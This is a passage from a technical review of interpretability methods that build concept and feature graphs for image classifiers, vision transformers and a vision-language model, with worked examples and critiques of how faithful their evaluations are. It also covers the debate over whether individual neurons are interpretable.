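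The graph for tow trucks covers all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16. In layer 1, concepts for oriented patterns and for brown feed a layer-2 concept for green and brown oriented patterns. In layer 8, "wheels" and "asphalt" feed "wheel on the road" in layer 9. Layer 13 has one concept for tow trucks and one for their surroundings, such as roads, trees, people or the car being towed, and both strongly affect the class. A heatmap could also show that the road matters, but the graph suggests that evidence from the wheels and the road merges around layer 9.

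The edge weights are hard to interpret. They measure how often a step helps, not how much, so a tiny but consistent effect gets a weight of 1. Measuring the distance to a cluster's centre can also obscure how strong a connection is. Suppose the later concept is a single number with an average of 10, and two regions have values of 8 and 12. An earlier concept that raises this number moves the first region closer to the average and the second further away, so the weight is 0.5 however strong the connection is.

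This may help explain why the average weights in ResNet50 were only 0.41 to 0.55 in the first three of four layers. The average was 0.92 in the last layer, where the edges lead to the class and their weights are calculated from its logit instead of a distance. Kowal and colleagues interpret the higher value as a stronger contribution from late concepts, but the change of formula could account for some of the increase.

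The edge weights were validated by averaging them over all paths from a concept to the class and comparing the result with the total logit that the concept's regions produced. The two were positively correlated in both convolutional networks and transformers. This is only a weak test of individual edges, because a path with weights of 1, 0.5 and 1 averages 0.83 even though its middle edge has no consistent effect.

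Kowal and colleagues also used the graphs to examine a photograph of a tricycle that ResNet50 had classified as a rickshaw. They matched each region of the photograph to the nearest concept in the two classes' graphs. The wheel and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, while the background and a collapsible hood matched rickshaw concepts from the second layer onwards. The hood is a plausible cause of the mistake, but matching regions by distance does not test whether removing the hood would correct the prediction.

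### Groups of neurons

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, use groups of neurons as nodes, where a neuron in a convolutional layer is a whole channel. They start from a class logit and work down through the layers:

1. Cut photographs of the class into patches of three sizes and find the 50 patches that activate the target neuron most.
2. Score each neuron in the layer below by integrated gradients, with the target neuron's activation as the output, and add up the scores over the 50 patches. Keep the 16 neurons with the largest absolute scores.
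3. Cluster the target's 50 patches by the average activations they produce in the layer below. Treat each cluster as one meaning of the target neuron, and score the 16 neurons separately for each meaning.
4. Repeat these steps for the neurons just kept. Then cluster the meanings of all the kept neurons in a layer, and group neurons that have a meaning in common.
5. Score the edge between two groups by adding up the scores between their members.

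A neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts can therefore belong to two groups. For each meaning, the method divides the 16 scores by the sum of their absolute values. If only three neurons had nonzero scores, say 6, −3 and 1, their edge weights would be 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1. Keeping the signs preserves inhibition, which Granular Concept Circuits discards.

Cao and colleagues look for the neurons whose removal would most change the target's top 50 patches. Testing every set of 16 is infeasible, so they estimate the effect with integrated gradients. For single neurons, the estimates correlated above 0.6 with the actual change in every layer tested, though the correlation weakened for larger sets. Compared with removing the neurons that have the largest weights into the target, removing those chosen by integrated gradients replaced about four more of the 50 patches in ResNet50, but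 less than one more in GoogLeNet.

The selected neurons matter to the classifier as a whole. Masking them in one late layer of GoogLeNet reduced accuracy to almost zero, while masking random neurons there had little effect. Keeping only the selected neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping random ones. These results support the choice of neurons but don't test the grouping, because they would be the same however the method had grouped the neurons.

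In a late layer of ResNet50, Cao and colleagues found groups of neurons for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Most of the images that the network had wrongly labelled as "bee" strongly activated the petal and background groups. Masking the neurons in those two groups changed the prediction to something other than "bee", while masking random neurons made almost no difference. The images whose "bee" logit fell most after masking a group contained that group's feature. This is better evidence of a misleading cue than the rickshaw example, because it comes from changing the network.

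### Concept vectors and Interlayer Concept Attribution

The two previous methods build a separate graph for each class. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, instead find one set of concepts per layer for the whole dataset. They treat the activations of all channels at one position, or of one token in a transformer, as a single vector. They sample one such vector from each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, favouring positions that contribute most to the output so that sky and grass don't dominate. They then split the vectors into clusters until there are eight times as many clusters as channels. The centre of each cluster is a concept vector.

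An instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF) shows what a vector represents with a heatmap of the pixels that produced it. This is especially useful in transformers, where attention can move information away from its source. For one learned feature in CLIP, labelled "despair", the most active patch was in an irrelevant part of the background, but the heatmap highlighted spilled pills.

The next step rewrites each activation vector x as a weighted sum of concept vectors:

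x = Σ_j u_j v_j + ε

Here v_j is a concept vector, u_j its coefficient and ε the part that the concepts fail to reproduce. A penalty on the size of the coefficients sets most of them to zero. Interlayer Concept Attribution (ICAT) then scores the edge from a source concept q to a target concept t as follows:

1. Replace the source layer's activations with their reconstruction, leaving out ε.
2. Run only the part of the network between the source and target layers.
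3. At each position in the target layer, take the cosine similarity between the resulting vector and the target concept. Multiply it by the target concept's original coefficient at that position, and add up the products to get S.
4. Use integrated gradients to divide S among the source coefficients.

ICAT(q → t) = Σ_p u_pq × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂u_pq dα

The sum is over positions p in the source layer, and α scales all the source coefficients together from zero to their actual values. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so a source concept that makes the target's activation stronger without changing its direction scores zero. An earlier version in *Decompose the Model* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2024) measured the projection onto the target vector instead, which does increase when the activation gets stronger.

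Kim and colleagues tested the scores on 100 ImageNet photographs, using connections between six blocks of ResNet50. They removed source concepts in order of score and measured how quickly similarity to the target concept fell, then added concepts in the same order and measured how quickly it rose. Integrated gradients did better in both tests than gradient times input, LRP, DeepLIFT and SHAP. Sometimes the similarity rose above its original value before the last concepts, which had negative scores, brought it back down.

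They report these results as curves and give no single number for the size of the advantage. The comparison also leaves out ITCAV and NeurFlow, so it does not show which kind of concept graph has the most accurate edges. The 2024 test was weaker still, because it used 20 photographs and compared against only a random order.

Cao and colleagues, however, provide independent support for integrated gradients. They found that it predicted the effect of removing neurons better than LRP and most other methods they tried, and about as well as a variant of SHAP. Both results come from convolutional networks, whereas LRP did better in the language-model test mentioned earlier.

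Sharing one set of concepts also lets us compare classes. In the ResNet50 graph for two birds, the house finch and the junco, both classes use concepts that Kim and colleagues labelled "bird chest" and "round head". For the house finch, a lower-layer concept for red also feeds "bird chest". Few parts of the photograph are red, but the classification depends heavily on the red concept.

### What the groups leave out

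Names like "round head" are easier to understand than channel numbers, but people still have to choose them. The example image closest to "round head" was a girl's head, which seems irrelevant to a junco without the other examples and the heatmaps. Most of the evidence that these graphs are readable consists of individual cases like this one.

The concept vectors also lose much of the original activation. Kim and colleagues measured the length of ε relative to the length of x for three ways of finding concepts in ResNet50:

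| Block | Clustering | Dictionary learning | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 1.90 |
| Layer 3.2 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.53 |
| Layer 4.2 | 0.51 | not run | 0.48 |

An error of 0.69 means that the reconstruction misses about 47% of the activation's squared length. The graph has no node for any evidence in that remainder, and ICAT's tests would not detect its absence because they also start from the reconstruction. The sparse autoencoders' errors above 1 are larger than the error from replacing every activation with zero. This suggests that the autoencoders were poorly trained or poorly suited to those layers, so the table is not a fair guide to what sparse autoencoders can achieve.

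The number of concepts chosen also shapes the graph. ResNet50's last stage has 2,048 channels, so Kim and colleagues' rule gives it 16,384 concepts. With 50,000 sampled vectors, there are only about three per concept, so some concepts may be little more than individual examples. Kim and colleagues' diagrams show only the top few concepts in each layer, but reconstructing one position in layer 3.2 takes about 27 concepts.

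Kowal and colleagues found that the number of concepts per layer peaked at around 20, roughly a third of the way through a network, and fell to about two at the end. But their method allows at most 25, so the peak might be higher with a looser limit. They acknowledge that a different rule for choosing the number of image regions could also change the graph. NeurFlow's selection of neurons is more stable. When Cao and colleagues varied the number of patches per neuron from 30 to 190, at least 14 of the 16 selected neurons stayed the same on average. That result does not show whether the groups would also stay the same.

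Finally, an edge between two concepts is not a physical connection, so a researcher cannot cut it the way Vi-CD patches a connection between a head and an MLP block. A step towards "asphalt" changes many channels at once, including channels that other concepts use, and its effect can reach the later layer by many routes. Kwon and colleagues criticise the Visual Concept Connectome on these grounds, since concepts that don't line up with the network's own units are hard to locate in the network. Setting a concept's coefficient to zero in ICAT removes the concept from all its edges at once. NeurFlow's neurons are real units that a researcher can mask, but masking one also affects all its edges.

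Kim and colleagues used one of their graphs to trace how ResNet50 mistook a tiger cat for a boxer dog. One route led from the upper half of the photograph to "boxer", and another led from the lower half to "tiger cat". They describe such accounts as plausible explanations, not proof of cause, and leave stronger tests by intervention to future work.

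## Graphs of learned sparse features in vision transformers

Kim and colleagues found their concept vectors by clustering, and in one block of ResNet50 the vectors missed almost half of the activation's squared length. Sparse autoencoders missed even more in that comparison, but on three vision transformers, other researchers have trained sparse autoencoders that miss less than 15% in every layer. These researchers use the learned directions, called features, as the nodes of a graph.

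### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses a version called TopK:

z = TopK( W_enc (x − b) )

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is one token's activation vector, and W_enc, W_dec and b are learned parameters. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The parameters are trained to reduce the error ε = x − x̂, where x̂ is the reconstruction of x.

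Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let x be (3, 4.5) and b be zero, and let the encoder measure how far x extends along each direction. The three entries are then 3, 4.5 and 5.4. With k = 1, only the third is kept, and the reconstruction is 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32). The error is (−0.24, 0.18), and its squared length is 0.3% of x's. A single feature accounts for almost all of x, even though both neurons are active.

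A transcoder imitates a computation instead of describing a state. It takes the vector x_i that enters the MLP block of layer i and predicts the block's output y_i:

z_i = φ(x_i E_i)

ŷ_i = z_i W_i

E_i and W_i are learned, and φ is a function that sets most entries to zero, such as TopK. A cross-layer transcoder also uses the features of earlier layers:

ŷ_j = z_1 W(1→j) + z_2 W(2→j) + … + z_j W(j→j)

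| Network | Input | What it reproduces | What the error contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | a layer's activations | the same activations | information in the layer that no active feature represents |
| Transcoder | the input to one MLP block | that block's output | the part of the output that the block's own features don't predict |
| Cross-layer transcoder | the inputs to an MLP block and all earlier ones | the last block's output | the part that features from all these layers together don't predict |

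A researcher can keep the reconstruction error as an extra node in the graph. The scores then still cover the whole activation, but nobody can say what that node represents. The researcher can instead drop the error and run the network on the reconstruction alone, but then a mistake in an early layer changes the input to every later layer.

### The residual replacement model

The residual replacement model uses sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at each layer of a model. It was applied to a ViT-B/16 classifier, CLIP's image encoder, and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. In the resulting graph, each node is either a feature in one layer or that layer's error term, and each edge connects nodes in adjacent layers.

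An edge combines everything the original network does between two layers, so the graph can show that a "wheel" feature contributed to a "freight car" feature, but not which attention heads or MLP neurons carried out the step. Vi-CD's circuits have roughly the opposite limitation, since they identify the heads and MLP blocks but not what information those components pass on.

The graph also leaves out position. ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens, so each pair of features has 38,809 token pairs. The method averages each feature's activation over all tokens and adds up the scores of all the token pairs. Since the graph uses only the total, the method can sum over the later layer's tokens before the backward pass. It then runs one backward pass per later-layer feature instead of one for every combination of feature and token. This makes the calculation about 200 times faster, so it takes a few seconds per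 image.

Averaging treats the class token like any other token, so the graph can't show when evidence moved to it from the patches. The ViT classifier depends on that step. The paper leaves these interactions to future work.

The score of an edge from feature u to a later feature d is

I(u → d) = ∇_d m · ∇_u d · (u − u′)

Here m is the logit of the target class minus the average logit of all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u across the dataset. This is attribution patching with the median activation in place of the activation on a corrupted photograph, so it needs no edited images. Suppose "green" has an activation of 3 and a median of 0.5. If each unit of "green" adds 0.4 to "round fruit", and each unit of "round fruit" adds 2 to m, the edge from "green" to "round fruit" has a score of 2 × 0.4 × (3 − 0.5) = 2.

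The circuit for an image comes from a backward search:

1. In the last layer, keep the k features with the largest effect on m.
2. In the layer below, add up each feature's edge scores towards the features just kept, and keep the k features with the largest totals.
3. Repeat down to the first layer.

Earlier methods for language models ranked a feature by its edges to all later features, while this one counts only edges to features already chosen for the circuit. Suppose feature A's edges total 1 to the chosen features and 6 to others, while feature B's total 4 to the chosen features and 0 to others. The earlier rule ranks A higher, and this one ranks B higher. As published, this rule adds signed edge values, so features that mainly count against the class rank near the bottom and tend to drop out.

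### Correcting noisy gradients

Gradients in vision transformers are often a poor estimate of a unit's contribution. One cause is normalisation, which rescales a token's vector before each block. A simplified version divides the vector by its length, so (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).

Let the output be the first entry, 0.6. A small change in either input also changes the length, so the gradients are 0.128 and −0.096. Activation times gradient gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which must add up to zero because doubling both inputs would leave the output unchanged. If we instead treat the length as a constant, the scores are 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output.

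The residual replacement model uses LibraGrad, a method that prunes and rescales parts of the backward pass, and extends it to learned features. With this correction, the contributions of the inputs and the network's constants add up exactly to the output. The sparse autoencoders also normalise their input, and the method treats the standard deviation in that step as fixed.

A corrected gradient is not always closer than the uncorrected one to the effect of an intervention. In the example, setting the second input to zero would raise the output from 0.6 to 1, yet that input's corrected score is zero. The best argument for the correction is that it selects better circuits.

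### How faithful the circuits are

The paper tested its circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. Each cell gives faithfulness, 1 − completeness and causality in that order, as percentages:

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9 / 81.0 / – | 24.7 / 82.6 / – | 25.0 / 87.7 / – |
| Neurons, full method | 61.4 / 94.2 / – | 42.8 / 94.4 / – | 32.4 / 95.4 / – |
| Random features | 30.2 / 78.1 / 35.6 | 27.5 / 90.1 / 33.9 | 27.0 / 84.4 / 31.1 |
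| Features, older ranking rule | 64.9 / 94.2 / 46.9 | 58.9 / 99.0 / 42.2 | 50.7 / 99.3 / 40.3 |
| Features, new ranking rule | 74.2 / 93.4 / 48.6 | 64.1 / 98.8 / 43.4 | 52.2 / 99.2 / 43.0 |
| Features, new rule and corrected gradients | 94.1 / 99.6 / 54.5 | 85.1 / 99.8 / 54.8 | 82.3 / 99.7 / 53.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from correcting the gradients, which adds 20 points of faithfulness on ViT and 30 on CLIP. The new ranking rule adds 9 points on ViT and less than 2 on CLIP. The correction also raises the faithfulness of neuron circuits on ViT from 26.3% to 61.4%, so uncorrected gradients would have made neurons look much worse there than they are. On CLIP, neuron circuits stay close to random even with the correction.

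The removal test tells us little here, because circuits of random features already score 78–90%.

The faithfulness figures are averages over many circuit sizes, from no features to all of them, so 94.1% does not describe the graphs with three features per layer that the paper displays. The paper also caps faithfulness at 1 before averaging, which stops an overshoot at one size from making up for a shortfall at another. However, the search tends to produce circuits that exaggerate the logit because they lack the evidence against the class, and the cap gives these circuits a perfect score.

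Both tests measure only the final output, so the paper adds a third, causality, which measures the features inside the circuit. This test ablates the circuit's features in one layer and measures the fractional drop in each of the circuit's later features. If two later features fall from 4 to 1 and from 2 to 1, the result is (3/4 + 1/2) / 2 = 62.5%. The final score averages over layers and circuit sizes.

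The full method scores about 54% on all three models, compared with 31–36% for random features. This is good evidence that the chosen features in different layers depend on one another, but weaker evidence about any single edge, because the test removes all the chosen features in a layer at once.

The paper's own version of Cross-Layer Attribution, run on the same features, scored slightly higher on causality for ViT and CLIP (57.2% and 55.1%) but far lower on faithfulness (56.3% and 36.7%). As in the earlier four-edge network, a procedure that ignores the class score can find strongly connected features that the answer hardly depends on.

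### What the graphs contain

To make the graphs readable, the researchers labelled 200 features in each layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. Features in the first layers are tied to the patch grid. One responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the whole corner falls inside one patch. Features in later layers depend less on the grid, and one in the middle of the network responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

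In the graph for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the early layers contain mostly features for green. A feature for round shapes appears in layer 6, counting from zero, and one for round fruits in layer 8. In layer 9, evidence about colour and shape combines in a feature that responds only to Granny Smiths.

Many edges in this graph pass a feature along largely unchanged. For every pair of adjacent layers, the later feature most similar in direction to an earlier one is also in the circuit, and for most pairs the strongest edge leads to it. This is expected in a residual stream, where earlier contents are carried forward. The edges that combine features are more informative about how the network computes its answer.

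The same method can explain a feature instead of a class, by using the feature's activation as m. For a curve detector in ViT, the graph runs from colour contrasts to lines and then to curves. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in a similar way, although it is a convolutional network.

Error nodes can matter in these graphs. One contributes to a feature for the left side of objects, and in the Granny Smith example, error terms appear to contribute significantly between layers 0 and 1 and between layers 8 and 9. Including them is at least better than omitting them, because readers can see that something unidentified contributed there.

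### Removing a misleading cue

The researchers also used the graphs to correct ViT's mistakes. They took seven ImageNet classes that often appear with a misleading cue, such as freight cars with graffiti or hummingbirds with bird feeders. For each class, they built a graph with three features per layer from one photograph, identified the misleading feature by hand and ablated it.

They then compared class scores for photographs of the real object with those for photographs that contained only the cue. The AUC, which is the probability that a random photograph of the object scores higher than a random photograph of the cue alone, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, which analyses all the training images of each class, reached an AUC of 0.917.

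The result is impressive because it comes close to SpuFix with one photograph per class. But the experiment used classes whose cues earlier work had already reported, so it doesn't show how often a person would notice an unknown cue. It also tests the choice of features, not the connections between them. A simpler ranking of features by their effect on the logit might have found the graffiti too.

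### Cross-layer transcoders on CLIP

The residual replacement model describes what the residual stream contains between layers but leaves the computation to the original network. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) tried to replace part of that computation by training cross-layer transcoders to imitate the MLP blocks in two versions of CLIP, one with 32-pixel-wide patches and one with 16-pixel-wide patches.

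Each layer has 12,288 features, 16 times the width of the residual stream. Two versions use TopK, which allows at most 128 of these features to be active per token, and a third learns a threshold for each feature. Each layer's features can contribute only to that layer and later ones, so a 12-layer model needs 78 decoder matrices. The transcoder therefore has about 15 times as many parameters as the MLP blocks it approximates, and is simpler only in that few features are active at once.

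The reconstructions explained 85–95% of the variance in the MLP outputs, averaged over layers. For CLIP with larger patches, the best version explained at least 96% in the first and last layers but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9. CLIP with smaller patches was generally easier to reconstruct, which Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest is because each token carries less information.

A harder test is to run CLIP with the imitations in place of the real MLP outputs. Errors can then accumulate, because each layer works on the altered output of the previous one. The table gives accuracy in percent for the model with larger patches and one of the TopK versions:

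| Dataset | Original | Class token only, all 12 layers | All tokens, last 5 layers | All tokens, all 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.74 | 62.08 | 51.12 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 43.36 | 43.10 | 39.12 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.86 | 80.44 | 68.90 |

Replacement works in the last few layers, and for the class token at any depth. When it also covers the patch tokens in the early layers, accuracy falls by 4 to 11.5 points. With smaller patches and learned thresholds, however, full replacement lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 only from 84.34% to 83.12%.

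The result for the class token is less impressive than it looks. The patches keep their original MLP blocks, and the class token can still collect their information through attention. The main results also don't include a run with the class token's MLP outputs set to zero, so accuracy might remain high because the imitation is good or because those outputs have little effect on the answer.

Ordinary transcoders were about as accurate as cross-layer ones, and slightly more accurate when they replaced every layer for all tokens. The advantage of cross-layer transcoders is that they divide each MLP output into contributions from different layers.

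### Which layers contribute

The contribution of layer i to the output of layer j is the vector c_i = z_i W(i→j). Chatzoudis and colleagues score it by how far it extends in the direction of the whole reconstruction:

score(i → j) = (c_i · ŷ_j) / ‖ŷ_j‖²

They average this over tokens and images. If three layers contribute (3, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 0), the reconstruction is (4, 0) and the scores are 0.75, 0.5 and −0.25. The scores always add up to 1, and a negative score means that the layer's contribution opposes the reconstruction.

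For patch tokens, most of each output came from the features of the same layer. For the class token, attribution was spread over many layers, and several early layers scored at least as high as the last one. Chatzoudis and colleagues take this to mean that the class token gathers information throughout the network.

That interpretation goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The real MLP block in layer 11 receives only the residual stream at layer 11. When information has been in the stream since layer 2, the transcoder can represent it with features from layer 2 or layer 11, and training determines which layer the contribution is attributed to. The published formula also has no constant term, so some features must reproduce the part of the output that is the same for every image. Early layers, where the class token has gathered little information from the image, could supply much of that part.

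To test the scores, Chatzoudis and colleagues changed the last MLP output. They removed the contribution of the highest-scoring layer for each image, or kept only the top four of the 12 contributions. These are the accuracies when they scored and changed only the class token:

| Dataset | All 12 contributions | Without the top one | Top four only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.31 | 59.91 | 60.72 |
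| COCO | 43.26 | 42.78 | 43.00 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.54 | 74.86 | 80.48 |

On ImageNet-100, the scores clearly identify an important contribution. Removing the top-scoring one lowers accuracy by nearly 6 points, while removing the eight lowest-scoring ones has almost no effect. On COCO, accuracy barely changes in either case, but the model's output probabilities shift much less when the top four are kept (a KL divergence of 0.016) than when the top one is removed (0.116).

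The result for CIFAR-100 is weak. Dropping eight supposedly minor contributions disturbed the output almost as much as dropping the most important one (KL divergences of 0.058 and 0.070). When the ranking used all tokens instead of the class token, the two accuracies were nearly equal, at 59.96% and 59.68%.

The test covers only one of the 12 MLP blocks and includes no comparison with four randomly chosen layers. The transcoders have thousands of features per layer, but the scores are for whole layers. In language models, researchers have connected such features into attribution graphs by holding some of the network's nonlinear steps fixed. Chatzoudis and colleagues leave tracing concepts through the layers to future work, along with the attention heads, which their transcoders do not model.

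### The dispute over neurons

Learned features require a second network, which always reproduces the model's activations with some error. A graph of neurons avoids this error because neurons are part of the model, so it would be preferable if people could interpret it. Researchers have been debating whether they can since October 2026.

The case for learned features starts with neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as the one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. For vision transformers, the best evidence is the blind rating study in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, in which raters favoured features over neurons in every layer. The researchers rated 640 neurons and features per layer, and 16 non-experts came to the same result. Circuits of features were also more faithful, as the table above shows.

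But "neuron" in that study appears to mean one of the 768 coordinates of the residual stream, since the autoencoders rewrite those coordinates. People who defend neurons as units of analysis mean the hidden units inside the MLP blocks. Each hidden unit passes through its own nonlinear function, which makes the network more likely to use it separately. Much less distinguishes a residual stream coordinate from a mixture of coordinates. The study's low scores for "neurons" are therefore weak evidence about MLP neurons.

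In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread its own founding examples. Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, which introduced several of them. Cammarata distinguishes polysemanticity, an observation about neurons, from superposition, which is only one possible explanation for it. People often confuse the two, as the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also stresses.

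Cammarata offers three pieces of evidence from image classifiers:

- If the network in *Zoom In* had really stored its car signal in the dog neurons, one would expect a later neuron to read it back out. Cammarata now points out that none does.
- The last layer of the original InceptionV1 has almost no readable neurons. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.
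- Versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes are all broadly readable. Smaller ones have coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, instead of neurons that mix unrelated things.

According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Dreyer and colleagues found a similar neuron that responds to triangular shapes in toy windmills and dogs' ears.

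A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is easier to describe if they share a shape, but its edge to a later unit still carries evidence of a cat in one photograph and of a car in another. The method of Dreyer and colleagues is a compromise that keeps the neuron and uses its incoming edges to separate the two cases. It may also be needed for neurons whose meanings share no obvious shape, such as the one that responds to printed letters and orcas.

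The retrained networks are the most persuasive part of the argument because they suggest that unreadable neurons are an avoidable fault of particular architectures. They help less with existing models. Cammarata reports that the original InceptionV1 architecture still produces messy deep layers when retrained, although even its least readable neurons seem to have started with one meaning and expanded to neighbouring ones. Evidence from a convolutional network also applies only indirectly to CLIP or DINOv2.

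Much of the other evidence for neurons comes from text-only models. In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job. The share depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as a single job.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, studied a related model. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert blocks raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is easy to tell apart from text on a neuron's subject.

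Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the word "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. If the same is true in vision, labelling nodes by their outgoing edges could make graphs of neurons much easier to read than labelling them by example images.

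The size of the graph may be a bigger obstacle than neurons with mixed meanings. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 language models need on each token to keep the loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron were readable, the full graph could still be far too large for a person to follow. Circuits for a single behaviour can be much smaller. Arora and colleagues' circuit for subject–verb agreement has about 200 neurons.

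Three other researchers quoted in the news report doubt that the essay changes much. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center writes that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. For circuits, that is the more important question, because a graph of perfectly readable neurons would still be misleading if the network mostly computes with groups of them.

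## Attribution graphs in vision-language models and image generators

An attribution graph divides each MLP output among individual features, rather than among layers as the transcoders trained on CLIP did. Its nodes are the transcoder features active on one input, and each edge measures how much one feature contributed to another. Anthropic researchers introduced these graphs for language models in 2025, and in 2026 other groups adapted them to a vision-language model and to image generators.

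### Making a model linear around one input

Replacing a transformer's MLP blocks with transcoders leaves three sources of nonlinearity. The attention weights and the normalisation factors depend on the input, and each transcoder sets most of its features to zero. An attribution graph fixes all three at their values for one input. Each attention head then copies content in fixed proportions, normalisation divides by a constant, and the same features stay active, so the model is linear because it only adds and multiplies by constants.

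*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) explains why this works for transcoders that use TopK. A feature that TopK selects keeps its pre-activation, the value it had before selection. As long as the selection doesn't change, contributions from earlier features add up.

For a source feature s and a later target feature t, the edge is

edge(s → t) = a_s × ( d_s · J e_t )

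Here a_s is the source feature's activation, and d_s is its decoder vector, which the feature adds to the residual stream per unit of activation. The target's encoder vector, e_t, converts the stream into the target's pre-activation. J is a Jacobian, a matrix that combines all the fixed routes from source to target through the residual stream and the attention heads. Since J leaves out routes through other MLP blocks, an edge measures only the direct effect. An effect that passes through a third feature appears as a path of two edges.

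Suppose a "stripes" feature on an image token has an activation of 4 and a decoder vector of (1, 0). A head at the last word of the prompt gives that token an attention weight of 0.5 and turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so it adds (0, 2) to the word's vector. The other sources bring that vector to (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4, and normalisation divides it by 4. A "zebra" feature then reads the result with the encoder vector (1, 2):

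| Source | Adds to the word's vector | After dividing by 4 | Edge to "zebra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stripes" feature | (0, 2) | (0, 0.5) | 1.0 |
| The word's own embedding | (2, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.7 |
| Transcoder error | (0.4, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.5 |
| Total | (2.4, 3.2) | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 |

The incoming edge values add up to the target's pre-activation, 2.2. In a real model, the biases also add a constant that isn't part of any edge.

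The third source is an error node, which here holds the part of an MLP block's output that the transcoder did not reconstruct. It has no incoming edges, so the trace stops there.

The sum is exact only for the original input. If we remove "stripes" and recompute the normalisation, the word's vector becomes (2.4, 1.2), and its length falls to about 2.7. The pre-activation of "zebra" then drops from 2.2 to 1.8, a loss of 0.4 rather than the 1.0 shown on the edge. Attribution graphs therefore still need to be tested by intervention.

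### Circuit tracing in Gemma 3

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents attribution graphs for Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google. The model's image encoder divides a picture into 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 image tokens. A 34-layer language model then processes these tokens together with the prompt's text. Yang and colleagues trained one transcoder for each MLP block in the language model, using text, captioned photographs, and questions about images. Each transcoder has about 164,000 features, at most 48 of which are active on any one token.

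The graph begins at the image tokens and word embeddings and ends at up to ten possible next words. Pruning keeps enough nodes to cover 80% of the influence on the output and enough edges to cover 98%. This usually leaves fewer than 2,000 features.

A person then has to work out what each feature represents. For text, one can look at the words that activate it most. Image tokens are harder because the encoder has already mixed information from different patches. Yang and colleagues estimate where each token's information came from with a method called attention rollout:

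1. In each of the encoder's last few layers, choose the heads whose attention is most concentrated and average their attention weights.
2. Add the identity matrix, which stands for the residual stream carrying each token's contents forward, and rescale each row to sum to 1.
3. Multiply the matrices from successive layers. Each row of the product is a heatmap for one token.

Rollout uses only the attention weights, not what the heads copy or what the MLP blocks do with it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the heatmaps sometimes miss the relevant region.

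Finally, people group features that seem to do the same job and add up the edges between groups. To help with labeling, Yang and colleagues look at how the features respond to 20–100 extra images related to the one under study. For a photograph of a sea otter, 30 more pictures of sea otters made the features much easier to interpret. But this could bias the labels, since a feature for wet fur may look like a sea-otter feature if most of the examples show sea otters.

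In the clearest intervention, Yang and colleagues gave the model the prompt "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars and then with one of Earth, and made a graph for each. In the Mars run, they suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated the ones they had found for Earth. The later features and the model's answer became Earth-related. This is good evidence that the chosen features affect the answer, but weaker evidence for the edges, because activating strong Earth features might produce "Earth" even if the graph had connected them wrongly.

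The Mars graph also contained features for rockets and space shuttles, although neither was in the picture. The sea otter picture activated a feature for sea lions, which look similar, and one for a stretch of Pacific coast where sea otters live.

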